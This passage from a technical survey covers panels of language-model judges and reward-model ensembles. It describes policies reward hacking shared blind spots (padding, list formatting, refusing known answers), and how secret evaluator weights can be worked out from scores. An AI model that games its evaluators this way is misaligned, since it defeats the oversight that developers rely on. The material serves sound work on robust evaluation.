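This is a good argument for using several measures, but it does not favour random weights over fixed ones. Manheim treats a 50% weight and a 50% probability as interchangeable here, and expects them to work differently only when there is an opponent. With people, a defence may be good enough if it makes cheating take more effort than pursuing the real goal, though Manheim acknowledges that this reasoning does not fully apply to AI.

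### Hiding what the evaluator will test

A risk-neutral optimiser may still behave differently if it does not know the average weights. In *Strategic Evaluation*, Truong, Wang and colleagues model this case with a benchmark organisation and a company that trains AI models. Each knows only some of the tasks that matter to society. The organisation tests the company's model on one task drawn at random from a private list, and the company trains the model to maximise its expected result.

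Suppose the list contains only mathematics and law, but the company thinks medicine is equally likely to be on it. The company will give all three subjects equal importance, even though the organisation cannot test medicine. If the company knew the list, a random draw would create the same incentive as publishing the average score for mathematics and law. The benefit comes from the company's uncertainty about the list, and it depends on its guesses being close to what society needs.

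A policy in training usually has no such beliefs. Its updates depend on the scores it receives, so an evaluator that the developer could use but never does has no direct effect. The model therefore applies better to companies preparing for an outside test than to reinforcement learning.

Repeated testing gradually reveals the list. Truong and colleagues assume that the company starts with accurate beliefs about what matters and then shifts them towards the tasks it has seen. If there are N possible tasks and the company has seen m of them tested (counting repeats), the resulting loss to society is at most

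4B × m/(m + N),

where B is the largest difference in score that any two models can have on one task. Since the loss can never exceed B, the bound is uninformative once m passes N/3. With 400 tasks, this takes 17 rounds at eight tasks per round, or 134 rounds at one task per round. Testing one task at a time keeps the list private for longer, but it makes the variance of the score about eight times as large.

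The organisation can counter this by adding tasks in areas it has neglected. Truong and colleagues simulated the process with 400 tasks based on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of exam-style questions. The tasks drew on eight underlying skills, and the organisation initially tested only four. Without corrections, the loss grew over 200 rounds, and grew faster when each round revealed more tasks. When the organisation moved 10% or 20% of its testing towards neglected areas each round, the loss rose at first and then fell. Results were worst when the organisation revealed many tasks and corrected slowly, a combination that Truong and colleagues describe as the default for many benchmarks.

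### The costs of secrecy

Someone who sees the mixture's scores can work out fixed weights even faster. Suppose they can run both evaluators in a mixture, with unknown weights w and 1 − w. Answer A scores 2 points above answer B on the first evaluator and 1 point below it on the second, and the mixture puts A ahead by 0.8. Then 2w − (1 − w) = 0.8, so the first weight is 0.6. With n evaluators, n − 1 suitable comparisons are enough. If the weights are random, they can find the mean weights by averaging over repeated scores.

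Every reward a policy receives in training reflects the weights, so reinforcement learning can exploit a secret mixture as easily as a public one, without the policy having to work out the weights. Secrecy offers more protection when the optimiser gets little feedback, as in a final test before release. Manheim similarly advises using a secret measure once and then replacing it.

Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to check an evaluation. Truong and colleagues warn that private benchmarks can reduce public accountability, and Manheim warns that people may see hidden or random measures as unfair. Random weights may also reflect the goal less well than carefully chosen ones. If officials choose the measures afterwards, they can favour a result they already wanted. Manheim suggests limiting this discretion by specifying the random procedure in advance. An AI developer could also log every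 draw, keeping the weights hidden from the policy but letting auditors check them later.

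## How many independent judges a panel contains

A mixture of evaluators protects against gaming only if its members make different mistakes, whether its weights are fixed, changing or secret. The most direct evidence on how much those mistakes differ comes from panels of language-model judges that vote on items with human labels.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The mathematical case for voting panels goes back to a theorem about majority decisions that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose each voter chooses between two options and has the same probability p, above one half, of being right, independently of the other voters. Then the probability that the majority is right rises with the (odd) number of voters and approaches 1. If p is 0.68, the majority is right 76% of the time with three voters and 87% with nine.

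If panel members vote independently and each is right with probability p, where p is above one half, adding two voters to an odd panel makes the majority more likely to be right. The new voters can change the result only if the panel was split by a single vote. In that case, setting aside one member of the majority leaves the others evenly divided, so that member decides the result and is right with probability p. The two new votes turn a wrong result into a right one with probability (1 − p)p², and a right one into a wrong one with probability p(1 − p)². The first probability is larger because p is above one half.

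Voters may not be independent even if they never communicate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) lists common causes that make people right or wrong together, such as shared evidence, shared concepts and a noisy room. For language models, overlapping training data is a likely common cause.

Suppose that a fifth of the items are misleading, and that each judge is right on 80% of ordinary items but only 20% of misleading ones. Each judge is then right 68% of the time, as before. If the judges' errors are independent within each kind of item, a majority of nine is right 79% of the time instead of 87%. Adding more judges can't raise the panel's accuracy above 80%, because a larger panel is more likely to be wrong on a misleading item. *Jury Theorems*, by Dietrich and Spiekermann, gives a version of the theorem for such cases, in which accuracy still rises with the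 number of voters but approaches a limit below 1.

### An encouraging start

Early results with language models were promising. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4, then the usual choice of judge, with a panel of three smaller models from different companies: Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5. The judges decided whether answers to factual questions matched a reference answer. The table shows their agreement with human judgments as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement.

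| Question set | GPT-4 | Panel members, worst to best | Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.627 | 0.726 to 0.749 | 0.763 |
| TriviaQA | 0.841 | 0.859 to 0.902 | 0.906 |
| HotpotQA | 0.830 | 0.815 to 0.873 | 0.867 |

The panel also cost seven to eight times less to run than GPT-4, and its ranking of chatbots was closer to that of human voters. But GPT-4 did worse partly because of its prompt. Telling it not to overthink raised its kappa on Natural Questions to 0.725, about level with the panel's weakest member.

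### Nine judges worth about two

Two years later, Kohli (2026) measured how far a larger panel falls short of independence in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. The nine judges came from seven model families and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They labelled 1,000 items from each of three parts of ChaosNLI, a collection of reasoning questions with 100 human labels per item. In MNLI and SNLI, the judge decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, the judge picks the better of two explanations for a pair of observations. Kohli counted the most common human label as correct.

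To predict how well independent judges would do, Kohli recorded how often each judge mistook one label for another, separately for items with low, medium and high disagreement among people. Kohli then simulated the votes, drawing each judge's independently at those rates. Separating the items by disagreement partly accounts for some being hard for everyone. The table also includes a test on RewardBench's pairs of answers.

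| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective number of judges | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Majority vote of the panel | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Prediction for independent judges | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |
| Shortfall of the panel, in points | 22.0 | 14.0 | 7.6 | 6.8 |

On MNLI, all nine judges were wrong on 51 items, while independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges. Rewording the prompt, reordering the labels or adding randomness to the answers barely changed the effective number of independent judges. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94.

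Choosing judges from different companies did little to reduce shared errors. The errors of two judges from the same company had an average correlation of 0.44, against 0.39 for judges from different companies, and each of the three most similar pairs combined judges from different companies. The difference was larger in *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of synthetic labels for e-commerce, with correlations of 0.53 within model families and 0.34 across them. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten open-weight judges were worth 3.51 independent ones, and that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate shared errors.

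Part of the low effective number reflects the items rather than the judges, because the formula counts shared difficulty as correlation when an item is hard for everyone. When Kohli drew ten human labels at random for each item, their effective number was only 4.0 to 5.8, even though the draws for any given item are independent. Many of the judges' errors were also minority opinions among people. On the 51 items that every judge got wrong, an average of 35% of people had chosen the panel's answer. But ambiguity cannot fully explain the low number, because the nine judges had an effective number of only 2.67 even on MNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed.

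### When a panel beats its best member

Kohli's best single judge clearly beat the panel on three of the four datasets, which seems to contradict Verga and colleagues. Kohli's explanation is that Verga and colleagues compared their panel with the average judge, and a panel can beat its average member without beating its best one. This fits their HotpotQA result, where the panel scored above the average of its members but below Claude 3 Haiku. But on their other two question sets, the panel narrowly beat all its members. In *SynthAVE*, the panel also outperformed every individual judge, even though its 21 combinations of models and prompts were worth only about 2.6 independent votes.

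A panel is more likely to beat its best member when the members are about equally good. Suppose one judge is right 90% of the time, two others are right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is then right only 79% of the time, because the two weaker judges can outvote the stronger one. In the results of Verga and colleagues, the gap between the best and worst members was 0.023 on Natural Questions, 0.043 on TriviaQA and 0.058 on HotpotQA. As the gap grew, the panel's lead over its best member fell from 0.014 to 0.004 to −0.006. The arithmetic would suggest this pattern, but three question sets are too few to establish it.

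Unequal accuracy alone cannot explain Kohli's results. In the simulation, independent judges with the same individual error rates beat the best single judge on every dataset, so correlation among the panel's judges must have removed that advantage.

### Why weighting the votes recovered so little

Kohli next tried to recover the lost accuracy by weighting each judge by its accuracy on other items. This raised the panel's accuracy on MNLI from 72.0% to 72.2% and made no difference on the other datasets. It is a weak test of reweighting because the weights were almost equal. On MNLI they ranged from about 0.64 to 0.72, so a smaller group of judges could never outvote a larger one, and the weights could only break ties, which occurred on 1.1% of items.

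Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, used a more ambitious method to estimate how often each observer makes mistakes in patient records when nobody knows the true answers. Their model gives each observer a table of how likely they are to report each label when a given label is true. With these tables and the frequency of each true label, Bayes' rule gives the probability of every possible answer to an item. The method estimates the tables and the true labels together by expectation maximisation, starting from a guess such as the majority vote.

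Passonneau and Carpenter, in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, give an example in which the model overrules the majority. Label 1 is true for 20% of items and label 2 for 80%. Two annotators report label 1 and a third reports label 2. If label 1 is true, the probabilities of these three reports are 0.75, 0.65 and 0.1. If label 2 is true, they are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.8. Multiplying gives

label 1: 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.1 = 0.00975

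label 2: 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.0768.

Dividing each product by their sum gives label 1 a probability of only 0.11.

Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if the annotators' errors are independent once the true label is fixed. If four more annotators copy the first, each copy multiplies the odds of label 1 by 0.75/0.4, and together they raise its probability from 0.11 to 0.61 without adding any information. Correlated judges distort the model's estimates in the same way.

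In Kohli's tests, the Dawid–Skene method lowered accuracy on MNLI to 70.7%. Its best result was on AlphaNLI, where it closed 10.5% of the shortfall. Kohli concludes that established weighting methods close at most 11% of the shortfall and that the bottleneck is the judges, not the algorithm. The 11% figure excludes a method that Kohli considers unstable. Much like minimum-variance weighting, this method bases the weights on the correlations between errors. It closed 20.6% of the shortfall on RewardBench but lowered accuracy on AlphaNLI from 88.7% to 86.2%.

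A weighting that gives all the weight to the best judge would have closed 46% of the shortfall on SNLI, 33% on AlphaNLI and 41% on RewardBench. Weights can therefore recover more accuracy than Kohli's conclusion suggests. But this weighting would not defend against gaming, since a policy would need to exploit only one judge.

### Thirty-two judges, counted in three ways

Adding more and newer judges did not solve the problem. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) ran 32 models from ten companies, including versions of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, on the same three ChaosNLI tasks. The researchers calculated the effective number of judges in three ways.

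| What the count measures | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| How far the judges get the same items wrong | 1.97 | 2.23 | 2.00 |
| How well their votes match the spread of human labels | 2.30 | 3.75 | 3.44 |
| How varied their errors are | 4.24 | 6.46 | 6.50 |

The first row uses Kohli's measure, and by that measure 32 judges were worth no more than Kohli's nine.

The second row gives the number of randomly chosen people whose labels would match the full set of 100 human labels as closely as the panel does. For each item, let h be the shares of the human labels that went to each option, and p̄ the shares of the judges' votes. The panel's error E is the average over items of ‖p̄ − h‖², the sum of the squared differences between the shares. The expected error for m random human labels is J/m, where J is the average of 1 − ‖h‖², so the panel is worth J/E people. Suppose people split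 60%, 30% and 10% over three labels on one item, and the judges split 90%, 10% and 0%. Then J is 0.54 and E is 0.14, so the panel is worth about 3.9 people on that item. Li and colleagues estimate that doubling the panel to 64 judges would add at most 0.12 to any figure in this row.

The third row is based on

k / (1 + (k − 1)q),

where k is the number of judges and q is, roughly, the average squared correlation between their errors. This is the usual formula for the effective number with squared correlations in place of the correlations themselves. Squaring makes a correlation of 0.5 count as only 0.25, which is one reason why these figures are higher. The other main reason is that this measure compares each vote with the full spread of human labels, while Kohli's compares it only with the most common one.

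More varied errors do not guarantee a more accurate average. Li and colleagues prove this with two panels of four equally accurate judges. In one panel, the judges form two pairs. Judges in the same pair always make the same errors, and the errors of different pairs are uncorrelated. In the other, the errors of any two judges have a correlation of ½. The average squared correlation is ⅓ in the paired panel and ¼ in the other, so the formula gives them diversities of 2 and 2.29. But the error of a panel's average depends on the unsquared correlations, which average ⅓ in the paired panel and ½ in the other. The average of the more diverse panel therefore has a 25% higher squared error.

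A judge can also add diversity by making unusual errors. On AlphaNLI, a panel's diversity was only weakly correlated with how well it matched the human labels, with a rank correlation of 0.22 to 0.42 depending on panel size. The correlation rose to about 0.95 after Li and colleagues adjusted for the size of the members' own errors.

### Replacing strong but redundant judges

Because diversity alone is an unreliable guide, Li and colleagues looked for panels that improved both diversity and accuracy. They examined every possible panel of five judges (about 200,000) and of seven (about 3.4 million) on the three ChaosNLI tasks and a fourth task about toxic comments. In all eight combinations of task and panel size, at least one panel was both more accurate and more diverse than the panel made up of the most accurate individual judges.

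Swapping at most two members of the original panel was enough to achieve this. Choosing the most diverse panel that was also more accurate than the original raised diversity by 25% to 56% and accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. The judges removed in these swaps ranked between 1st and 6th of the 32 in individual accuracy, and their replacements ranked between 15th and 32nd. Choosing the most accurate panel instead raised accuracy by 0.7 to 2.7 points and still improved diversity.

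Replacing a judge with a less accurate one can improve a panel if the new judge's errors are independent of the others'. Suppose three judges are each right 80% of the time, two of them always make the same errors, and the third errs independently. The matching pair always outvotes the third judge, so the panel is right 80% of the time. Replacing one of the pair with an independent judge that is right only 70% of the time raises the panel's accuracy to 86.4%. No reweighting of the original three could do this, because any weighted vote follows either the pair or the third judge, and both are right 80% of the time.

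Li and colleagues measured these improvements on the same items they had used to choose the panels. With 1,000 items, a gain of 0.1 points is a single item, and a search through thousands of panels could easily produce a gain that small by luck. The gains in diversity were much larger, so they are less likely to be due to luck.

### Confident errors that other judges repeat

Judges with different designs can still make the same errors. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared three language-model judges with Jev, a model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers and writes no text. They took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of seven sets of rated texts, including essays and chatbot replies. The language models gave the same wrong answer as Jev in 242 of 252 verdicts (96.0%) on these texts. If their errors had been independent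 of Jev's, the rate would have been about 50.3%, based on how often the same judges gave that answer to other texts with the same criterion and correct rating.

A second model of this kind, Perplexity's Decider, gave a similar result. The language models repeated 86.5% of its most confident errors, compared with an expected 47.9%, but on a set of essays by language learners they repeated its errors no more often than expected. Replacing the judges with more expensive models from the same companies made little difference for Jev. The new judges repeated 94.8% of its confident errors.

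Some of these errors are open to dispute, because 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors on texts with several human raters were on texts where the raters had disagreed with one another. Jev's confident verdicts were also right more often than its doubtful ones on six of the seven sets. But when a confident verdict is wrong, adding these other judges to a mixture is unlikely to correct it. The median verdict of a panel did not clearly beat the panel's most accurate member in any of the tests by Rao and Callison-Burch.

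### Choosing members before tuning weights

Hedge and similar rules weight each judge by its own record, so they tend to favour the judges that Li and colleagues removed. To find redundant judges, a developer needs to know which items each judge got wrong, not only how many. This takes human labels, but perhaps not very many, since Kohli's estimate of the effective number settled after about 200 to 300 items. Choosing members is a kind of weighting in which most available judges get zero weight and the rest get equal weight. It can outperform finer tuning because it can bring in judges from outside the current panel and doesn't require the developer to estimate an exact weight for each one.

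A developer who chooses panel members only by their effect on the effective number can still miss a useful one. In *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, Shu (2026) added a signal from a different kind of evidence, such as running a program's tests, to panels that judged computer code. The signal did not measurably change the effective number, but it was useful when the margin was one vote, the only case in which replacing a single vote can change the result. A rule that used the signal on 16.2% of items raised accuracy from 82.44% to 85.62%. Using the signal alone gave 87.60%, so it may be better to give a much more accurate evaluator more than one vote.

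None of these studies trained a policy against its panel. The items were fixed in advance, and in ChaosNLI they were sentences from existing datasets, not answers written to get a high score from a judge. All nine of Kohli's judges were wrong on about 5% of MNLI items, so such items have little effect on the panel's average accuracy. A policy rewarded for high scores would learn to produce more outputs like them, and the effective number measured beforehand would then overstate the protection. Fixed items can also understate a panel's usefulness, because they don't measure the benefit of a member that would catch an exploit the best single judge misses.

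## Errors that every evaluator shares, and outside checks

When every evaluator overrates the same outputs, a mixture protects no better than a single evaluator, and training makes those outputs more common.

### Reward models that differ only in their random seeds

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, studied how much the members of an ensemble need to differ. They pretrained Google's T5 language model five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which set the initial parameters and the sample of text. They then fine-tuned each copy as a reward model five times, again with different seeds, for each of three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, replying helpfully in a dialogue, and writing news summaries that agreed with the article. This gave 25 reward models per size and task. They compared ensembles of five models from different pretraining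 runs with ensembles of five models that shared a pretraining run and differed only in fine-tuning.

The 25 models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. The largest, with 3 billion parameters, picked the Reddit summary that people preferred 71.4% of the time, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. They differed more when choosing the best of 16 summaries. Two of these models chose the same summary 57% of the time if they shared a pretraining run and 40% if they did not. Models from the same run also gave higher scores to each other's choices, which suggests that they shared more errors.

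The table shows how often the selected answer beat one from the starting model, according to a larger reward model. The ensembles used the average score.

| Source of the score | Reddit summaries, best of 64 | Dialogue, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Five with different fine-tuning seeds | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Five with different pretraining seeds | 90.0% | 81.6% |

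Reinforcement learning moved the policy further from the starting model and caused more damage. The next table gives the larger model's score for dialogue policies trained against the smallest reward models (220 million parameters). A lower drift penalty lets the policy move further.

| Drift penalty λ | Single reward model | Different fine-tuning seeds | Different pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
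| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

Using different pretraining seeds delayed the fall and made it smaller, but did not prevent it. With the 3-billion-parameter reward models, scores for both kinds of ensemble were still rising at the lowest penalty tested. Coste and colleagues, who had reached a more hopeful conclusion about ensembles, used labels from a gold model, while Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference labels for the first two tasks.

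### Exploits that every member rewarded

Some exploits survived even in ensembles with different pretraining seeds. In the dialogue data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers were lists. After training, about half of the policy's answers were lists, whether it had trained on the ensemble or on any one of three of its five members. Reddit summaries doubled in length, and so did the longest passage they copied from the post. A policy trained for factual consistency wrote shorter news summaries and left out numbers, which gave it fewer chances to be wrong.

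Eisenstein and colleagues suggest the reward models all extrapolated in the same wrong direction once the policy left the range of their training data. Suppose slightly longer summaries are better within that range, and five reward models learn to add 0.08, 0.09, 0.10, 0.11 and 0.12 points per extra word. A summary padded with 50 useless words gains between 4 and 6 points from each model. The average rises by 5, the average minus one standard deviation by 4.3, and the minimum by 4, so the two cautious rules reward the padding almost as much as the average does.

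Models from different developers can still share blind spots. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes training a small Qwen model on the average score from four evaluators: the model itself and frozen models from Meta, Hugging Face and Mistral. Accuracy on school mathematics rose at first but fell with longer training, while the average score kept rising.

A shared error can also make a policy abandon good answers. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained two models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". An answer earned 1 point if the judge accepted it and 0 if not, while "I don't know" earned half a point. Strict judges tended to reject correct answers about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. In the 750 training questions, the model correctly named only twelve such capitals,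 and a majority vote of five judges rejected ten or eleven of those answers. On new questions, the two trained models said "I don't know" for 85% and 95% of the former states' capitals they had known.

In one controlled test, Yue and Vance changed only the verdicts on those twelve answers. Refusals rose from 5% when the grader accepted all twelve to 90% when it rejected all twelve. Models trained with a single strict judge still knew the capitals, and when the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", they correctly answered at least 90% of the questions they had refused. The problem was not visible in overall accuracy or the overall refusal rate, because the models refused less often on other kinds of question.

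### Why disagreement is an unreliable alarm

Developers might hope that evaluators will disagree when something is wrong. To see when this fails, write each evaluator's error as eᵢ = c + uᵢ, where c is the shared error and the uᵢ are separate errors, independent of c and of each other. With n equally weighted evaluators, the variance of the mixture's error is

Var(c) + Var(u)/n.

Measure disagreement as the average squared distance between the individual scores and their mean. Once the constant offsets are removed, its expected value is

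((n − 1)/n) × Var(u).

The shared error does not appear in this formula because it shifts every score and their mean equally. Two panels of five evaluators show the effect.

| Panel | Var(c) | Var(u) | Variance of the mixture's error | Expected disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate errors only | 0 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Mostly shared errors | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.08 |

The evaluators in the second panel disagree a tenth as much as those in the first, yet the panel's error variance is 4.6 times as large. This can happen because disagreement reflects only the errors that averaging reduces, and averaging does not reduce an error that every evaluator shares.

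Disagreement can still point to ambiguous prompts or to items where one more label would change the result, but it is less clear that it helps in training. Afrin and Shihab found that training on prompts with high disagreement scored 0.023 higher with a held-out judge than training on random prompts. However, they had only three pairs of training runs, and the 95% interval ran from −0.023 to 0.069. They also cite a 2022 experiment by Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving, in which labelling the examples that an ensemble was unsure about worked no better than labelling random ones.

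### Why scores alone cannot reveal a shared error

A more sophisticated statistic than disagreement would not solve the problem. Afrin and Shihab prove this from their model of a score, rᵢ(y) = q(y) + bᵢ + eᵢ(y), in which each evaluator's errors average zero over the candidate answers. Take any function h(y) that also averages zero, and move it from the errors into the target quality:

q′(y) = q(y) + h(y),  eᵢ′(y) = eᵢ(y) − h(y).

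The new errors still average zero, and the scores are unchanged:

q′(y) + bᵢ + eᵢ′(y) = q(y) + h(y) + bᵢ + eᵢ(y) − h(y) = rᵢ(y).

The same scores are consistent with many different shared errors. Suppose five evaluators all score a long answer 2 points above a short one. The long answer may be 2 points better, or the two may be equally good and every evaluator may overrate length by 2 points. Training on the panel improves the answers in the first case but only makes them longer in the second. Collecting more scores from the same evaluators cannot show which case is true.

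A reweighting rule that uses only the panel's scores must choose the same weights in both cases. Even a developer who knew about the shared error could not remove it by reweighting, because every mixture contains the full error.

Extra assumptions can get around the proof. CARE, one of the rules in Afrin and Shihab's comparison, does so by assuming a structure for the hidden influences on the judges. Without such assumptions, the developer needs information from outside the panel.

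### How consensus can demote the judge who is right

Reweighting can help if at least one judge lacks the error, but only with an outside source of truth. Suppose four of five judges favour padding, the fifth does not, and all five agree on everything else. A developer weights each judge by how often its verdict matches the majority's. While padding affects 5% of verdicts, the fifth judge matches the majority 95% of the time and has 0.19 of the total weight. Once the policy has learned to pad and padding affects 60% of verdicts, that share falls to 0.09, so the only accurate judge loses influence as the exploit spreads.

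Exponential weights make this much worse. If the developer runs Hedge with h = 0.5 and treats the majority as correct, 60 dissenting verdicts cut the fifth judge's weight to about one part in 40 trillion. With true labels for the same 60 items, that judge would get almost all the weight.

Discarding the items on which judges disagree can remove many doubtful cases, but it does not remove errors that every judge makes with confidence. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* adds that majority decisions can get worse even as the average correlation between judges' errors falls, if the new errors are concentrated in one group of judges. It proposes using a small set of trusted labels to choose the voting method. Given 100 human-labelled examples from each of eight factuality datasets, this procedure chose a plain majority vote every time. The labels therefore did not improve on majority voting in those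 tests, although they might help with a panel that has an unusual pattern of errors.

### Anchors and their noise

An anchor is a source of information about target quality from outside the panel, such as human labels or an exact checker. Most anchors are noisy. Suppose an anchor gives the value q(y) + η₁, where the noise η₁ has mean zero and variance τ² and is independent of the panel's errors. Evaluator i's error measured against this anchor is eᵢ − η₁. The −η₁ term is the same for every evaluator, so the anchor's noise looks exactly like a shared error. It raises the apparent variance of the mixture's error from Var(ē) to Var(ē) + τ², which makes the panel look riskier than it is. It does not change the disagreement between evaluators.

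A second anchor with its own noise η₂ can remove the distortion. Multiply the mixture's two measured errors and average over many answers:

average of (ē − η₁)(ē − η₂) = Var(ē) − average of ēη₁ − average of ēη₂ + average of η₁η₂.

The last three terms are zero if the anchors' noise is independent of the panel's errors and of each other. In a simulation by Afrin and Shihab, the true variance was 0.625 and each anchor's noise had a variance of 1. The estimate was 1.626 with one anchor and 0.623 with two.

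The independence assumption matters a great deal. If both anchors overrate long answers exactly as the panel does, that bias cancels out when the panel is compared with either anchor, and the panel appears to have no shared error. To a developer, the two comparisons would then seem to confirm separately that a bad panel is sound.

Afrin and Shihab also compared two real anchors, reward models built on Llama and Mistral. The anchors' rankings correlated at 0.42 on school mathematics and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where the estimated quality loss from the panel's choices was 4.0 using one anchor and 7.3 using the other. Only the mathematics answers could be checked exactly. On problems with at least one correct candidate answer, the anchors ranked a correct answer first 73% and 66% of the time, compared with 62% for the panel they were meant to check.

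### A certificate that needs too many labels

With two suitable anchors, a developer can try to certify a panel, which means limiting the selected answer's error with a stated probability. Afrin and Shihab take m prompts and two answers to each. For each anchor, they subtract the mixture's measured error on one answer from its measured error on the other, which removes the prompt's offset. Half the product of the two differences, averaged over prompts, estimates the variance of the mixture's error. They then add a margin for sampling error,

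C₁C₂ √(log(1/δ) / (2m)),

where C₁ and C₂ are the largest possible differences under each anchor and δ is the accepted chance that the margin is too small. If v is the estimate plus the margin, the error of the best of K answers is at most

√(2v log(K/δ)) + (c/3) log(K/δ),

where c is the largest possible error. The whole statement holds with probability at least 1 − 2δ.

They tested the certificate on school mathematics, using exact answer checking and a held-out reward model as the two anchors. With 80 pairs of answers, C₁ = C₂ = 2 and δ = 0.025, the margin was 0.61, while the median variance estimate was 0.017. The certificate was valid but uninformative in all 855 combinations of panel, scoring rule and number of draws, because it never improved on the limit set by the range of the scores. Reducing the margin to the size of the estimate would take about 100,000 pairs.

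Even that many pairs would not be enough with these settings. For 32 draws and c = 2, the second term of the limit is already 4.8, more than the largest possible error, 2. A developer can learn more by labelling the selected answers directly. If the overstatement of individual answers has a standard deviation of 0.5, 400 labels are enough to estimate its average to within about 0.05. This estimate applies only to the policy and number of draws tested, so the developer has to repeat the check as training proceeds.

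### When a held-out evaluator is not independent

A cheaper check is to score the results with an evaluator that was not used in training. Translation researchers often optimise a system with one automatic metric and report its results with another. In *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) tested whether the second metric stays trustworthy. They generated 20 candidate translations of each sentence with a model and used a metric to choose among them. For English to Chinese, choosing with COMET raised the average COMET score from 87.2 to 88.4, but lowered the score from chrF, which counts matching character sequences, from 43.2 to 39.8.

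This could have been a real improvement that chrF missed, so they compared it with the improvement from switching to a model ten times larger, which involved no metric. With the larger model, COMET and chrF agreed on the direction of change for more than 70% of translations. When they used COMET to choose the translations, agreement fell to about 63%, and translations with no change in chrF gained almost 2 COMET points on average. Normally, a gain of that size would mean that people preferred the new system about 95% of the time.

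Choosing translations with BLEURT, another neural metric, distorted COMET scores similarly but less strongly, even though nobody had optimised for COMET. The two metrics have similar designs and training data. Their average scores moved in opposite directions for English to Chinese but together in the other three language directions tested. Human ratings confirmed the problem. In a 2024 translation competition, a system that chose its translations with COMET ranked first in all 11 language pairs on automatic metrics, but not in the human evaluation.

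Pombal and colleagues tried to correct the inflated scores by predicting COMET from other metrics, using translations that no metric had selected. COMET's accuracy in ranking the affected system barely changed against all competitors (from 0.8277 to 0.8278) and rose slightly against the strongest ones (from 0.678 to 0.685). The best version reached 0.866 using only metrics that compare a translation with a human reference, which is itself outside information. However, they found this version by trying several on the same test data.

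Reward models have the same weakness when used as checks. Eisenstein and colleagues scored answers with a larger model trained on the same preference data as the ensembles. When they used PaLM 2, a language model that had not been trained on those data, to judge the answers, they found more cases in which further training made the answers worse.

Choosing a strong judge from another company may not help much. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* reports that GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91% to 93% of RewardBench pairs, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The errors of leading models had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of small open-weight models, so a weaker judge may be a more independent check. Rao and Callison-Burch found that even a different kind of model, a judge that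 writes no text, can repeat the same mistakes.

### Checking the answers on which judges agree

Many systems add a check only when their judges disagree, whereas *JuryProbe* (Zhou and Lin, 2026) directs extra checks at cases where they agree. Three small language models judged short factual claims, half of them true and half altered to be false. Zhou and Lin first used labelled false claims to measure how often all three judges accepted the same one. For altered numbers that a stronger model could detect, this happened 15.9% of the time, about three times the rate expected if the judges erred independently. For altered names, the rate was 3.1%, but this was 18 times the independent rate.

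If the judges share too many of these errors, the system has the same judges recheck every claim that a majority accepted, this time with a trusted reference text. The table shows the results for altered numbers, with 150 true and 150 false claims in each test.

| When the judges get a reference | False claims accepted | True claims accepted | Extra judge calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 42.7% | 58.1% | 0 |
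| When they disagree | 20.1% | 76.2% | 420 |
| When a majority accepts the claim | 0% | 58.1% | 454 |
| Always | 0% | 100% | 900 |

Checking disagreements took almost as much work as checking accepted claims, but corrected none of the mistakes that the judges made unanimously. However, a system that checks only accepted claims never reconsiders true claims that the judges wrongly rejected. The improvement comes from the reference, which gives the judges information that changing their weights could not supply. The preliminary measurement is only for deciding whether to use references.

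These results depend on good references. When a simple search tool replaced the trusted texts, false acceptances on scientific claims still fell from 21.1% to about 2%, but acceptance of true claims also fell, from 59.5% to about 30%. References can also make judgments worse. The judges accepted 13.8% of false, self-contradictory claims when they always had a reference, and 1.3% when they never had one.

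A measurement made before the errors change can also give false reassurance. Zhou and Lin began with claims on which the system correctly decided that it needed no references, then replaced the false claims with ones containing altered numbers. Without a new measurement, the system accepted 42.9% of the false claims. A policy in training could cause the same kind of change by finding a new exploit, so the developer would need fresh labels throughout training.

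### Retraining the evaluators on new outputs

Fresh labels can help correct a shared error as well as reveal it. In the example of the padded summaries, every reward model adds between 0.08 and 0.12 points per extra word, so every mixture of them does too, whatever the weights. If people label some padded summaries as worse, a reward model retrained on those labels can learn to subtract points for padding.

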